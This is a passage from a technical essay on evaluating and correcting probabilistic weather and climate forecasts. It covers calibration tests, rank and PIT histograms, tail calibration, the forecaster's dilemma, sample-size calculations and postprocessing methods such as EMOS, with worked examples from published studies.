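Murphy's formula is exact only if the forecasts take a limited number of distinct values. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore define its terms as differences in score. Miscalibration is how much the score improves when the CORP frequencies replace the stated probabilities, and discrimination is how much better those frequencies score than a constant forecast of f̄. For Niamey, they compare ECMWF's ensemble, a corrected version of that ensemble, a forecast based on past weather records, and a purely statistical forecast.

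| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Corrected ensemble | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
| Past weather records | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 |
| Statistical forecast | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

The ensemble was better than past weather records at telling wet days from dry ones, but its probabilities were so poorly calibrated that always forecasting the local frequency of wet days would have done better. Correcting the probabilities removed most of the miscalibration, but also about a third of the ensemble's ability to tell wet days from dry ones.

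Forecasters often report a skill score, which is the improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the largest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally not proper even if the underlying score is, so a forecaster may gain by misstating her beliefs. For the Brier skill score, this gain becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows, but a dozen forecasts are too few to rely on that.

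### Rank histograms and the probability integral transform

A rank histogram tests the whole ensemble, whereas reliability diagrams and Brier scores test one threshold at a time. For each occasion, the forecaster sorts the m ensemble members and records which of the m + 1 possible positions the outcome falls in. If five members forecast 4, 7, 9, 12 and 18 mm and the outcome is 11 mm, it falls in the fourth of six positions. If the outcome is exchangeable with the members, all positions are equally likely, so the histogram should be flat over many occasions.

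For a continuous forecast distribution F, the equivalent of the rank is F(y), the probability that the forecast gave to values no higher than the outcome y. This is the probability integral transform, or PIT. The normal curve fitted to the five rain forecasts gives a PIT of 0.57 for 11 mm. If outcomes really come from F, then

Pr(F(Y) ≤ u) = Pr(Y ≤ F⁻¹(u)) = u,

so the PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, even if F is different every day.

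The shape of an uneven histogram suggests how the forecasts are miscalibrated. The table gives the expected shares of PIT values when forecasts and outcomes are both normal.

| Forecast | Lowest tenth | Middle eight tenths | Highest tenth | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 80% | 10% | flat |
| Spread half what it should be | 26% | 48% | 26% | U |
| Spread twice what it should be | 0.5% | 99% | 0.5% | hump |
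| One standard deviation too low | 1% | 60% | 39% | slope |

With few outcomes, any histogram will be uneven by chance, so forecasters use a significance test, usually chi-squared. The chi-squared test ignores the order of the bins, so shuffling the bins of a U-shaped histogram would destroy the U shape but leave the result unchanged. In *Alternatives to the Chi-Square Test for Evaluating Rank Histograms from Ensemble Forecasts*, Elmore recommends tests from the Cramér–von Mises family, which account for the order and are more powerful in small samples.

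### Flat histograms from bad forecasts

Hamill (2001) warned in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* that an unreliable ensemble can produce a flat histogram. His example, as Dirkson and Buehner describe it, mixes forecasts with opposite biases and forecasts with too much spread. We can reproduce the effect with three equally common kinds of day and outcomes drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

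| Kind of day | Forecast mean | Forecast standard deviation | Lowest tenth | Highest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | −0.5 | 1 | 3.7% | 21.7% |
| Too high | 0.5 | 1 | 21.7% | 3.7% |
| Too wide | 0 | 1.3 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| All days | | | 10.1% | 10.1% |

Each tenth of the combined histogram holds between 9.7% and 10.2% of the outcomes, even though the forecast is wrong every day. Distinguishing this histogram from a flat one would take many thousands of outcomes.

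Biases that vary from day to day can also produce a U-shaped histogram. Suppose an ensemble has the correct spread but is one standard deviation too high on half the days and one too low on the rest. The lowest and highest tenths then each hold 20% of outcomes. Someone who takes this as a sign of too little spread will widen the ensemble, which flattens the histogram but leaves the biases in place. Hamill recommends splitting the forecasts by situation and checking that each group's histogram is flat.

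Dirkson and Buehner study a subtler case, in which forecasts exaggerate departures from normal conditions. For example, let the predictable part μ of a temperature anomaly have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the actual anomaly be μ plus random noise with variance 1. A forecaster knows μ but gives a normal distribution with mean 1.5μ and variance 1.25. The error of her forecast mean is the noise minus 0.5μ, so its variance is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, the same as the variance she states. Her PIT histogram is flat, and her average spread matches her average error. But if μ is 2, she gives a 50% chance of an anomaly above 3 degrees when the true chance is 16%.

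The forecaster could find this fault by comparing the long-run variance of her ensemble members with that of the outcomes. Over all days, the members have a variance of 3.5, while the outcomes have a variance of 2. Dirkson and Buehner propose checking, at each place and lead time, whether members and outcomes have the same long-run mean and variance, and whether members correlate with the outcome as strongly as with one another. They also find signs of such exaggerated variation in an operational weather ensemble, and warn that tuning the spread until the standard checks look right can make forecasts worse.

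### Calibration at high thresholds

A flat PIT histogram is weak evidence about rare events because almost all the outcomes in it are ordinary. If a forecaster gives a 0.1% chance each day of more than 30 mm of rain and the true chance is 0.5%, she understates the risk by a factor of five but misplaces only 0.4% of the PIT values.

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, prove that a uniform PIT distribution doesn't imply calibration in the tail, and that the reverse doesn't hold either. They test two things for a high threshold t. One is how often outcomes exceed it, which they compare with the stated probabilities:

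(number of outcomes above t) / Σ (1 − Fᵢ(t)).

A ratio above 1 means that the stated probabilities are too low. The other is how far outcomes go beyond t once they exceed it. For each such outcome y, they compute

(F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)),

which is the PIT within the part of the forecast distribution above t, and should again be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both tests are necessary. A forecaster who doubles every tail probability can pass on severity and fail on frequency, while one who gives high probabilities on the wrong days can have the right total but fail badly on severity.

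They applied these tests to one-day-ahead rain forecasts from ECMWF's 51-member ensemble for 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018, which gave 81,548 forecasts with outcomes. The raw ensemble was biased and had too little spread. They corrected it statistically in two versions, one assuming that rain follows a logistic distribution, a common choice, and the other a generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution, which can have a heavier upper tail.

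Both corrected versions looked much better calibrated overall, and the logistic one had the better CRPS, by about 1%. But its tail was too light, and it was still badly miscalibrated at 10 and 15 mm. Only about 1% and 0.5% of earlier measurements had exceeded those thresholds. Anyone choosing by CRPS and PIT histogram would have picked the version with the worse probabilities of heavy rain.

The GEV version did better but did not pass every test. For the frequency of exceedance, its p-values at 5, 10 and 15 mm were 0.59, 0.13 and 0.04, and for severity they were 0.00, 0.01 and 0.83. These p-values assume that the cases are independent, which is doubtful for stations under the same storm. If cases above 15 mm were as common as in the earlier measurements, even this large archive holds only around 400 of them.

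### The forecaster's dilemma

Even when forecasts of extremes matter most, judging forecasters only on the occasions when an extreme happened rewards them for always saying 100%, because the Brier penalty on those occasions is (1 − p)². Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma* how badly this can distort a comparison.

One simulation drew μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/3, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 2/3. A "perfect" forecaster gave the second distribution, an "unconditional" forecaster always gave the long-run distribution of outcomes, and an "extremist" gave the perfect forecast shifted up by 2.5. The simulation scored all three on 10,000 outcomes, then again on only the outcomes above 1.64, the highest 5%.

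| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, extreme cases only | Weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist scores better than the perfect forecaster when only extreme cases are counted, because an extreme outcome is usually partly predictable and partly bad luck. Among cases with an outcome of 2.1, the perfect forecaster's mean averages 0.7 and the extremist's averages 3.2, which is closer. The perfect forecaster appears to have underestimated the danger, even though no one with the same information could have done better. The problem is worst for events that are hard to predict. If μ explained most of the variation, the perfect forecaster would score better on the extreme cases too.

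*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes an incentive to exaggerate the chance of a crisis. A forecaster who exaggerates gains a reputation if a crisis comes and loses nothing if it doesn't, because nobody then checks the forecast.

The solution is to select cases by the forecast, never by the outcome. For example, a forecaster can look at all the days with a stated chance above 50%, because a calibrated forecast remains calibrated in that group. To emphasise extremes in a score, she can use the weighted CRPS in the last column, which integrates the Brier score over high thresholds only but includes every case. It ranks the perfect forecaster first again, but only by 0.001 over someone who knows nothing about the day in question. In their first experiments on how reliably a test picks the better of two forecasts, Lerch and colleagues found that weighted scores had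 no advantage over ordinary ones.

### How many outcomes a test needs

Suppose a forecaster states a 70% probability on n independent occasions, but the true probability is 50% each time. We want n to be large enough to detect this miscalibration with 80% probability (the test's power), using a test that wrongly rejects a calibrated forecaster 5% of the time.

Let p be the stated probability and q the true one, with q below p. If p is right, the observed share of events has mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n), so the test rejects when the share is more than 1.96 standard deviations from p. If q is right, the share has mean q and standard deviation √(q(1 − q)/n). It falls below the lower limit 80% of the time if that limit is 0.84 of these standard deviations above q. Therefore

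p − 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n) = q + 0.84√(q(1 − q)/n),

and solving for n gives

n = [(1.96√(p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(q(1 − q))) / (p − q)]².

For p = 0.7 and q = 0.5, n is 44. If p is correct, about 31 events should occur, and the test rejects p if 24 or fewer occur, or 37 or more.

This calculation assumes independent events, but outcomes often come in clusters, such as rain at neighbouring stations on one day. If a cluster has b events, each with variance v, and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their total is

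bv + b(b − 1)ρv = bv[1 + (b − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is how many times more events the test needs. For clusters of ten with a correlation of 0.3, it is 3.7, which raises the required number of events from 44 to about 160.

| Stated | True | Independent events | Clusters of ten, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 44 | about 160 |
| 70% | 60% | 172 | about 640 |
| 10% | 20% | 86 | about 320 |
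| 10% | 5% | 239 | about 880 |
| 1% | 2% | 979 | about 3,600 |

The figures use a normal approximation, which is rough for the 1% forecasts. Each figure is the number of forecasts needed to test one stated probability, so testing several probabilities separately takes that many forecasts for each.

A cluster of ten events in this example carries only as much information as 2.7 independent ones. Enlarging the cluster barely helps, because a cluster of any size is equivalent to at most 1/ρ, or 3.3, independent events. The tester needs more clusters instead, and a fair number of them just to estimate ρ. Ignoring the correlation is worse than having a weak test, because a tester who treats the 160 clustered events as independent will reject a perfectly calibrated forecaster about 31% of the time instead of 5%.

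Training a model on the actual amounts can get more out of a short record than training it only on whether they exceeded the threshold. *Forecasting rare exceedance events* (Baggio and Muzy, 2026) compared the two approaches on wind and rain in south-eastern France. Models trained on the amounts gave better exceedance forecasts, and their relative advantage grew as exceedances became rarer. But a model of the amounts has to assume a shape for the tail, and a poor choice can make the forecasts worse, as it did for the logistic rain forecasts.

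### What one outcome can show

A single outcome can refute a stated probability of 0% or 100%, but not one of 70%.

A single outcome can still be evidence for one forecast over another. If Ann said 70%, Bob said 30% and the event happens, the outcome was 70/30 ≈ 2.3 times as probable on Ann's forecast as on Bob's. Someone who assumed that one of the two forecasts was correct, and initially thought each equally likely to be, should now give Ann's a 70% chance of being correct. If Bob had said 1%, the ratio would have been 70, which is strong evidence from one event. We therefore learn most from a single outcome about forecasters who were very confident.

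If a forecaster's distribution for an arrival date has a 99% interval of 10 to 30 months and the event comes after 4 months, that is strong evidence against her forecast. But this one outcome can't show whether her distribution was centered too late or was too narrow, and those faults call for different corrections.

Asking several questions about one event does not provide several independent tests of calibration. If the event arrives after 14 months, that one number determines whether it came within 12, 18 and 24 months. Asking more forecasters the same question doesn't help either. If fifty people state a probability that the best AI system's time horizon will have reached 80 hours by April 2028, all fifty forecasts will be scored against the same outcome. The correlation in the cluster formula is then 1, so the fifty forecasts provide one independent test of calibration.

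## Learning the correction from past forecasts and outcomes

A weather service whose probabilities are miscalibrated can fit a statistical model relating past ensembles to what happened, then apply it to today's ensemble. Meteorologists call this postprocessing. It assumes that today's ensemble will be wrong in the same ways as the ensembles in the record.

### A regression for the mean and the variance

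The simplest correction regresses past outcomes on past forecasts and centers a normal distribution on the regression's prediction, with a variance estimated from the regression's past errors. This removes bias and gives the distribution a realistic width. But the width is the same every day, even when wider disagreement among the day's forecasts indicates more uncertainty.

In 2005, Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, proposed letting the variance depend on the spread. Their method is known as EMOS. For members X₁, …, Xₘ with variance S², the forecast for the outcome Y is the normal distribution

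N(a + b₁X₁ + … + bₘXₘ, c + dS²).

The coefficient a corrects a constant bias, and the b coefficients give more weight to members that have been more useful. The coefficient c is the part of the variance that stays the same every day, and d determines how much the day's spread adds to it. Neither c nor d can be negative. If spread and error were unrelated in the past, the fitted d is close to zero.

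When the members are exchangeable, there is no reason to weight them differently, so the forecaster uses a single coefficient for the ensemble mean.

With t for the threshold, since c is now a coefficient, the exceedance probability is

Pr(Y > t) = 1 − Φ((t − a − b₁X₁ − … − bₘXₘ) / √(c + dS²)).

### Fitting by minimum CRPS

Gneiting and colleagues choose the coefficients that give the lowest average CRPS over a set of past cases. For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the CRPS of an outcome y is

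σ[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π], where z = (y − μ)/σ

and φ is the standard normal density. A computer searches numerically for the best coefficients. The search may stop at a solution that is only locally best, so its starting values matter.

We can check that this leads to the right width. Suppose the forecast mean is correct and the errors are normal with standard deviation s. Using the form of the CRPS based on average distances, the expected score is

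√(2/π) · √(σ² + s²) − σ/√π.

Setting the derivative with respect to σ to zero gives 2σ² = σ² + s², so the best width is σ = s, but the minimum is quite flat. If s is 2.4, the expected score is 1.35 at the correct width, 1.46 (8% worse) at half that width and 1.57 (16% worse) at twice that width. With differences this small, a handful of past cases can't reliably distinguish a good width from a bad one.

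The traditional alternative is maximum likelihood, which chooses the coefficients that make the past outcomes most probable. This is equivalent to minimising the ignorance score. The penalty for a large error grows with z², rather than with z as in the CRPS, so a few very bad forecasts can make the fit widen every forecast. In the temperature forecasts described below, the 66.7% intervals from maximum likelihood contained 72.7% of outcomes and averaged 5.9 degrees wide. Those from minimum CRPS contained 68.6% and averaged 5.4 degrees.

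### The Pacific Northwest test

Gneiting and colleagues tested EMOS on 48-hour forecasts from a five-member ensemble run by the University of Washington. All five members used the same weather model, but their starting conditions came from different analyses of the atmosphere. The ensemble ran on 102 days between January and June 2000, with 16,015 observations of sea-level pressure and 56,489 of temperature. They estimated the coefficients for each forecast from the 40 most recent days with known outcomes. The test covered the last 39 days.

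The reported intervals have a nominal coverage of 66.7% because an outcome exchangeable with the five ensemble members should fall between the lowest and highest of them four times in six.

| Forecast | Outcomes inside the 66.7% interval | Average width | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure: recent observations only | 67.0% | 11.83 mb | 3.32 |
| Pressure: raw ensemble | 53.9% | 3.93 mb | 1.61 |
| Pressure: each member corrected for bias | 40.7% | 2.77 mb | 1.66 |
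| Pressure: EMOS | 65.9% | 4.71 mb | 1.39 |
| Temperature: raw ensemble | 28.7% | 2.55 degrees | 2.07 |
| Temperature: each member corrected for bias | 31.1% | 2.44 degrees | 1.89 |
| Temperature: EMOS | 68.6% | 5.43 degrees | 1.61 |

For temperature, more than 70% of outcomes fell outside the raw ensemble's range, and EMOS had to make the intervals about twice as wide. For pressure, correcting each member's bias separately made the intervals worse. It moved the members closer together without making their mean much more accurate, so even more outcomes fell outside their range.

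EMOS doesn't always widen the forecast. In 28% of the pressure cases, its interval was narrower than the range of the raw members.

These results come from one spring in one region. Pressure at neighbouring stations is strongly correlated, so the thousands of observations are far from independent. The researchers also chose the 40-day training period for pressure after comparing periods of 19 to 62 days on the same 39 test days, which may make the results look slightly too good. The effect is probably small, because the scores were almost constant for training periods between 30 and 45 days. Shorter periods gave intervals that were too narrow, and longer ones made the forecasts slowly worse, presumably because the model's biases change with the seasons.

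### A forecast for Hope Airport

One of the forecasts was for the pressure at Hope Airport in British Columbia. The five members ranged from 1003.7 to 1016.8 mb, while the 66.7% interval from EMOS was 1007.3 to 1011.9 mb. The middle of that interval, about 1009.6 mb, is the forecast mean. The fitted variance coefficients were c = 5.74 and d = 0, so the standard deviation was √5.74 ≈ 2.4 mb. The probability of a pressure above 1012 mb was therefore

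1 − Φ((1012 − 1009.6)/2.4) = 1 − Φ(1.0) ≈ 16%.

The actual pressure was at the 28th percentile of the forecast distribution, or about 1008.2 mb.

Because d was zero, the width depended only on the size of past errors, not on how much that day's members disagreed. EMOS would have given the same 16% if all five members had agreed on the same forecast mean. Over the 40 training days, the correlation between the ensemble variance and the squared error of the ensemble mean was only 0.11, compared with 0.33 over the whole six months.

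### Members that nearly duplicate one another

Three of the five members started from analyses by the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP), and the correlations between their forecasts ranged from 0.93 to 0.97. The fit for Hope Airport treated these three very differently.

| Source of starting conditions | Weight in EMOS | Weight when none may be negative |
|---|---|---|
| NCEP, AVN analysis | 0.38 | 0.31 |
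| NCEP, Eta analysis | −0.16 | 0 |
| NCEP, NGM analysis | 0.01 | 0 |
| Canadian Meteorological Centre | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| US Navy | 0.29 | 0.25 |

A weight of −0.16 makes little physical sense, because it means that the forecast pressure falls when that member's pressure rises and the others stay the same. When members almost always agree, the regression can distinguish them only by their small differences, so a slight change in the training data can change the weights a lot.

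Gneiting and colleagues therefore tried EMOS+, a version that doesn't allow negative weights. It sets any negative weight to zero, recalculates S² from the remaining members, and refits until no weight is negative. For pressure, it consistently kept one of the three NCEP members and dropped the other two. The CRPS with all five members was 1.39, with or without the restriction, and it was the same when they removed those two members from the start and used only the other three.

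Dropping the near-duplicates also raised d for pressure, from mostly negligible in ordinary EMOS to mostly above zero in EMOS+, which suggests that the near-duplicates had hidden a relationship between spread and error.

An inaccurate member may deserve more weight than an accurate one if the accurate one's forecasts mostly repeat the information in another member's, so a member's weight does not measure its accuracy.

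### When one normal curve is the wrong shape

EMOS gives a single-peaked, symmetric distribution, which suits pressure and temperature. If the members fall into two groups, for example because a storm may pass north or south of a town, Bayesian model averaging may suit them better. Raftery and colleagues introduced it for weather ensembles in 2005. It corrects each member, puts a normal curve around it and averages the curves using weights fitted to past cases:

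Pr(Y > t) = Σ wₖ[1 − Φ((t − aₖ − bₖXₖ)/σ)].

This is the kernel smoothing described earlier, with the weights and the width learned from past outcomes. Each weight wₖ is the estimated probability that member k will be the best.

Suppose half the weight is on corrected forecasts of 1004 mb and half on 1016 mb, and σ is 2 mb. Bayesian model averaging gives a 2% chance that the pressure will be between 1008 and 1012 mb. A single normal curve with the same mean and variance gives 25%. For a pressure above 1012 mb, the two methods give 49% and 38%.

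The variance of the averaged distribution is σ² plus the weighted variance of the corrected members, so it can never be smaller than that weighted variance. EMOS can give a narrower distribution, which helps when large disagreements between members have not meant large errors. With only a few members, it is also hard to tell whether an apparent split into two groups is real, and Gneiting and colleagues considered a single peak unlikely to be a great disadvantage for a five-member ensemble.

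### Logistic regression

A forecaster who needs the probability for only one threshold can model it directly. Logistic regression codes each past outcome as 1 if it exceeded the threshold and 0 if it didn't, then fits

log(p/(1 − p)) = α + βx,

where x could be the ensemble mean. It doesn't require the forecaster to choose a distribution for the rainfall itself.

Separate fits for several thresholds can contradict one another. Suppose x is the mean forecast rainfall in millimetres, and the fits give α = −3 and β = 0.2 for more than 10 mm, but α = −6 and β = 0.4 for more than 20 mm. When the mean forecast is 20 mm, the fits give a 73% chance of more than 10 mm and an 88% chance of more than 20 mm, which is impossible.

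The meteorologist Daniel Wilks solved this problem by including the threshold in the equation. A version of his extended logistic regression for rainfall is

log(p/(1 − p)) = α + βx − γ√t,

with γ above zero. Every threshold now has the same slope β, so the probability always falls as t rises. There are only three coefficients to fit, and they give a probability for any threshold, including those between the ones used in the fit. The equation also implies a complete distribution, in which the square root of positive rainfall follows a logistic curve. The forecaster has therefore made an assumption about the shape after all.

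### Isotonic distributional regression and its limits

Isotonic distributional regression assumes only that a higher forecast never means a lower chance of exceeding a threshold. For each threshold, it sorts the past cases by forecast instead of stated probability, then applies the merging procedure from the CORP reliability diagram. Vannitsem and colleagues note that the forecaster has very few decisions to make when using it. The example here applies it to six invented days.

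| Ensemble mean (mm) | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rainfall (mm) | 3 | 9 | 5 | 14 | 8 | 22 |
| Fitted chance of more than 7 mm | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fitted chance of more than 10 mm | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Fitted chance of more than 20 mm | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The probabilities are always consistent with one another, but with only six past days, several of them are 0% or 100%. The method always gives a 0% chance of more than 25 mm, because no past day was that wet. It therefore works best with a long record and thresholds that outcomes have exceeded many times.

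Some machine-learning methods also can't forecast values outside the range of their training data. One is the quantile regression forest, which averages many decision trees. Vannitsem and colleagues describe attempts to overcome this limit by fitting a parametric distribution to the forest's output.

### Neural networks and ensembles trained on the CRPS

In EMOS, the forecaster specifies how the mean and variance depend on the ensemble, whereas a distributional regression network learns this relationship. The network takes many inputs, such as forecasts of other weather variables and the station's location, and outputs the parameters of a chosen distribution. Like EMOS, it can be trained by minimising the CRPS. It suits a forecaster with a large archive and many useful inputs whose combined effect is hard to specify.

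Developers can also train a machine-learned weather model to produce the ensemble itself. The model receives the state of the atmosphere together with random numbers, and different random numbers produce different members. ECMWF's AIFS-CRPS is one such model, trained with a loss based on the CRPS.

The fair CRPS for two members shows how this training can produce a useful spread. For members x₁ and x₂ and an outcome y, the score is

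½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|.

The score is zero if the outcome lies between the two members, and otherwise it is the distance from the outcome to the nearer member. The expected score is lowest when the members and the outcome come from the same distribution. The model has to draw both members at random from one distribution. If that distribution is too wide, they will often land on the same side of the outcome and far from it, and if it is too narrow, the outcome will often fall outside the pair.

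A model trained this way still needs a calibration test on new data, because its average CRPS can be low even when its probabilities of extreme events are poor, as happened with the logistic rain forecasts in the previous section.

### One threshold or the whole distribution

A model for a single threshold focuses on the event that matters to the user, but it discards the amounts. With a threshold of 10 mm, a day with 9.9 mm of rain and a dry day both count as 0, although the wetter day is much more informative about the chance of heavy rain.

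The cost is easy to calculate for n independent outcomes from one normal distribution. The share of outcomes above a threshold has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true probability. Alternatively, we can estimate the mean and standard deviation and read the probability from the fitted normal curve. If the threshold is z standard deviations above the mean, the variance of this estimate is approximately

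φ(z)²(1 + z²/2)/n.

The 1 in the brackets comes from uncertainty about the mean and the z²/2 from uncertainty about the standard deviation. Dividing the variance from counting by the variance from the fitted curve gives the number of outcomes counting needs for each one the curve needs to reach the same precision.

| True probability | Outcomes needed for counting, per outcome needed for the fitted curve |
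|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 1.6 |
| 1% | 3.8 |
| 0.1% | 15 |

This advantage depends on the normal shape being right.

*Comparison of Model Output Statistics and Neural Networks to Postprocess Wind Gusts* (Primo, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) tested both approaches at 170 German weather stations. The study used a 20-member ensemble from the German weather service and focused on gusts above 25 knots (about 46 km/h). The service's method, ModelMIX, first predicts the gust speed by linear regression, then uses logistic regression to estimate the probability of exceeding each threshold. The other methods forecast the whole distribution of gust speeds.

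All the methods improved on the raw ensemble. EMOS, which used a truncated logistic distribution instead of a normal one, tended to give probabilities that were too low, while ModelMIX and the neural networks tended to give probabilities that were too high. The neural networks had the best Brier scores except in the first few hours, when ModelMIX benefited from wind observations made after the weather model started its run. When Primo and colleagues gave a network those observations too, it did slightly better than ModelMIX. Calibration contributed little to the differences in score, so most of the networks' advantage came from distinguishing windy hours from calm ones.

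The ranking stayed mostly the same for stronger gusts, but very strong gusts were too rare to support a firm conclusion. We can't tell how much of the difference came from forecasting a whole distribution, because the networks were also more flexible than the regressions in ModelMIX.

Baggio and Muzy avoided this problem in their comparison for south-eastern France by using the same neural network and inputs for both approaches, changing only the output and the training objective. For forecasts one hour ahead of wind speeds exceeded 0.5% of the time, the logarithmic score (lower is better) was 0.019 for the threshold model and 0.010 for the distribution model. For forecasts six hours ahead at the rarest rain thresholds, the distribution model did better than always stating the long-run frequency, but the threshold model did worse.

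Their theoretical analysis explains why the gap grows. With N training cases and an event of probability p, a threshold model learns mainly from the roughly Np cases in which the event happened, while a distribution model learns from all N. In a simplified model with normal errors of known size, the ratio of the error variance of the distribution model's probabilities to that of the threshold model's probabilities shrinks in proportion to p ln(1/p) as the event becomes rarer.

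The choice of distribution made little difference in Baggio and Muzy's rain forecasts. Lognormal and inverse Gaussian distributions performed similarly, and a Weibull was slightly worse. All three allowed for dry hours, though, and Baggio and Muzy warn that an unsuitable distribution could remove the advantage. Their scores combine the test days with the days used to decide when to stop training, but they report that the test days alone gave the same ranking, with noisier results.

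A threshold model is a reasonable choice when the event is common and the record is long, especially if nobody knows the right distribution. Modelling the amounts is usually better for a rare event, as long as the forecaster checks how well the distribution fits in the tail.

### Correcting forecasts of heavy rain

*Radar Maxima* (Hess, 2025) describes a German weather service product that shows how the rarity of events limits the usefulness of even a large archive. For each of 399 stations, the product forecasts heavy rain within 40 km, defined as the hourly amount exceeded over 5% of that area. Like ModelMIX, it estimates the amount by linear regression and then the exceedance probabilities by logistic regression. Hess trained it on 13 years of forecasts and tested it on 2024.

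A single station records more than 25 mm of rain in an hour about once every 4.3 years, and more than 40 mm about once every 30 years. Fourteen years of data from a typical station would therefore contain about three events above 25 mm, and most stations would have none above 40 mm. For thresholds of 5 mm and above, Hess fitted one logistic regression to all the stations together. This provides many more events, although several stations may record the same storm.

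The corrected probabilities were more reliable than the raw ensemble's, but those above 5% were still too high. They remained skilful up to 21 hours ahead, while the raw ensemble had little skill beyond 12 hours. That comparison exaggerates the benefit of the correction, because rain somewhere near a station is easier to forecast than rain exactly at it.

On 27 June 2024, the product completely missed the hour's most intense rain, which fell on Germany's north coast. The ensemble contained no sign of it, and Hess notes that a statistical correction can't supply a signal that its input lacks. Some forecasters who tried the product complained that it lowered the probabilities too much. Hess attributes the complaint partly to their focus on extreme events, which makes them sensitive to missed warnings and tolerant of false alarms.

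### When the forecasting system or the climate changes

Weather services regularly improve their models, and each improvement can make the old correction wrong. With a short training period, forecasts from the old model soon drop out of the training data, but the data contain few cases and hardly any extremes. A longer period includes more extremes but mixes the errors of several model versions.

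The amount of data used in the wind-gust study varied widely between methods.

| Method | Training data from | Average number of cases per fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| EMOS | May 2018 | 585 |
| EMOS with many more inputs | December 2010 | 3,243 |
| ModelMIX | December 2010 | about 500,000 |
| Distributional regression network | December 2010 | 564,217 |

Primo and colleagues fitted EMOS separately for each station and forecast hour, but trained each network on all the stations together. EMOS did better when fitted only to data from after the weather service upgraded its model in May 2018. The networks did slightly better with the longer record, which included inputs indicating which version of the weather model had produced each forecast. Combining all forecast hours and both daily runs made one network's training set 38 times larger but improved its forecasts only slightly.

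The evidence for EMOS is mixed. Primo and colleagues cite Lang and colleagues (2020), who found that several years of data gave better results than a sliding window of recent days, even though the weather model had changed during those years.

Ideally, the weather service would run the new model on past dates to produce a long record of hindcasts with the same kinds of error as today's forecasts. Vannitsem and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of computing power that could otherwise be used to improve the model. Without hindcasts, a correction fitted to recent days often gets worse for a while after an upgrade.

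A changing climate can also introduce errors, even if the weather model follows the change perfectly. The weights for Hope Airport add up to 0.88. If the weights in a temperature correction had the same total and both the members and the outcomes became 2 degrees warmer, the corrected mean would rise by only 1.76 degrees, leaving the forecasts 0.24 degrees too cold. A fit to the last 40 days would soon correct this by raising a, but a fit to several decades would take much longer.

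### How many outcomes are enough

EMOS has m + 3 coefficients for an ensemble of m members, so a five-member ensemble requires eight. Six of them, a and b₁ to b₅, determine the mean. With only six past outcomes, the regression can usually fit them all exactly. The errors and the fitted variance are then zero, so the next forecast gives a probability of 0 or 1 for crossing the threshold.

A forecaster with few past outcomes can estimate fewer coefficients by leaving the ensemble mean uncorrected and estimating only a constant width from past errors. Suppose the forecasts are unbiased and their errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. If n past errors have root mean square s, then ns²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom, which gives a confidence interval for σ. The table shows what this interval implies for a threshold 2s above the forecast, where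 a normal curve of width s gives a 2.3% probability of crossing.

| Independent past errors | 90% interval for σ | Corresponding probability of exceeding the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67s to 2.09s | 0.1% to 17% |
| 10 | 0.74s to 1.59s | 0.3% to 10% |
| 40 | 0.85s to 1.23s | 0.9% to 5% |
| 420 | 0.95s to 1.06s | 1.7% to 3% |

The Pacific Northwest study had about 157 pressure observations a day, or 6,300 in each 40-day training period. Suppose the errors at any two stations on the same day were normal with a correlation of 0.3. The estimated width depends on the squared errors, which would have a correlation of 0.3² = 0.09. By the earlier formula for clusters, each day would then count as about 10 independent errors for estimating the width, and the whole period as about 420 if the days were independent. A forecaster with five independent past errors could estimate a width by the same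 method, but the interval for the exceedance probability would run from about one in 700 to one in six.

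## Few models with shared errors

Climate scientists can't use a long record of outcomes to correct their forecasts, as a weather service does. The temperature in 2100 is a single outcome, and it is decades away. They also have only a few dozen models, many of them closely related, so an error in one is likely to appear in others. Any probability therefore depends on how much error the models share, which the spread of their forecasts doesn't show.

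### Why the spread misses a shared error

Let xᵢ be the forecast of member i, y the outcome and eᵢ = xᵢ − y the error. Suppose every error has mean zero and variance s², and every pair of errors has the same correlation r, which is zero or positive. We can then write each error as

eᵢ = c + dᵢ,

where c is the shared error, with variance rs², and dᵢ is the member's own error, with variance (1 − r)s². All these parts are independent of one another.

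The difference between two members is xᵢ − xⱼ = dᵢ − dⱼ, so the shared error cancels. The expected variance of the members around their mean, calculated with divisor m − 1, is therefore only

s²(1 − r).

Averaging the members reduces their own errors but leaves the shared error untouched. The error of the ensemble mean has variance

rs² + (1 − r)s²/m = s²(1 + (m − 1)r)/m.

With independent errors it would be s²/m. The effective number of models is the number of independent models whose mean would be as accurate as this one:

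m/(1 + (m − 1)r).

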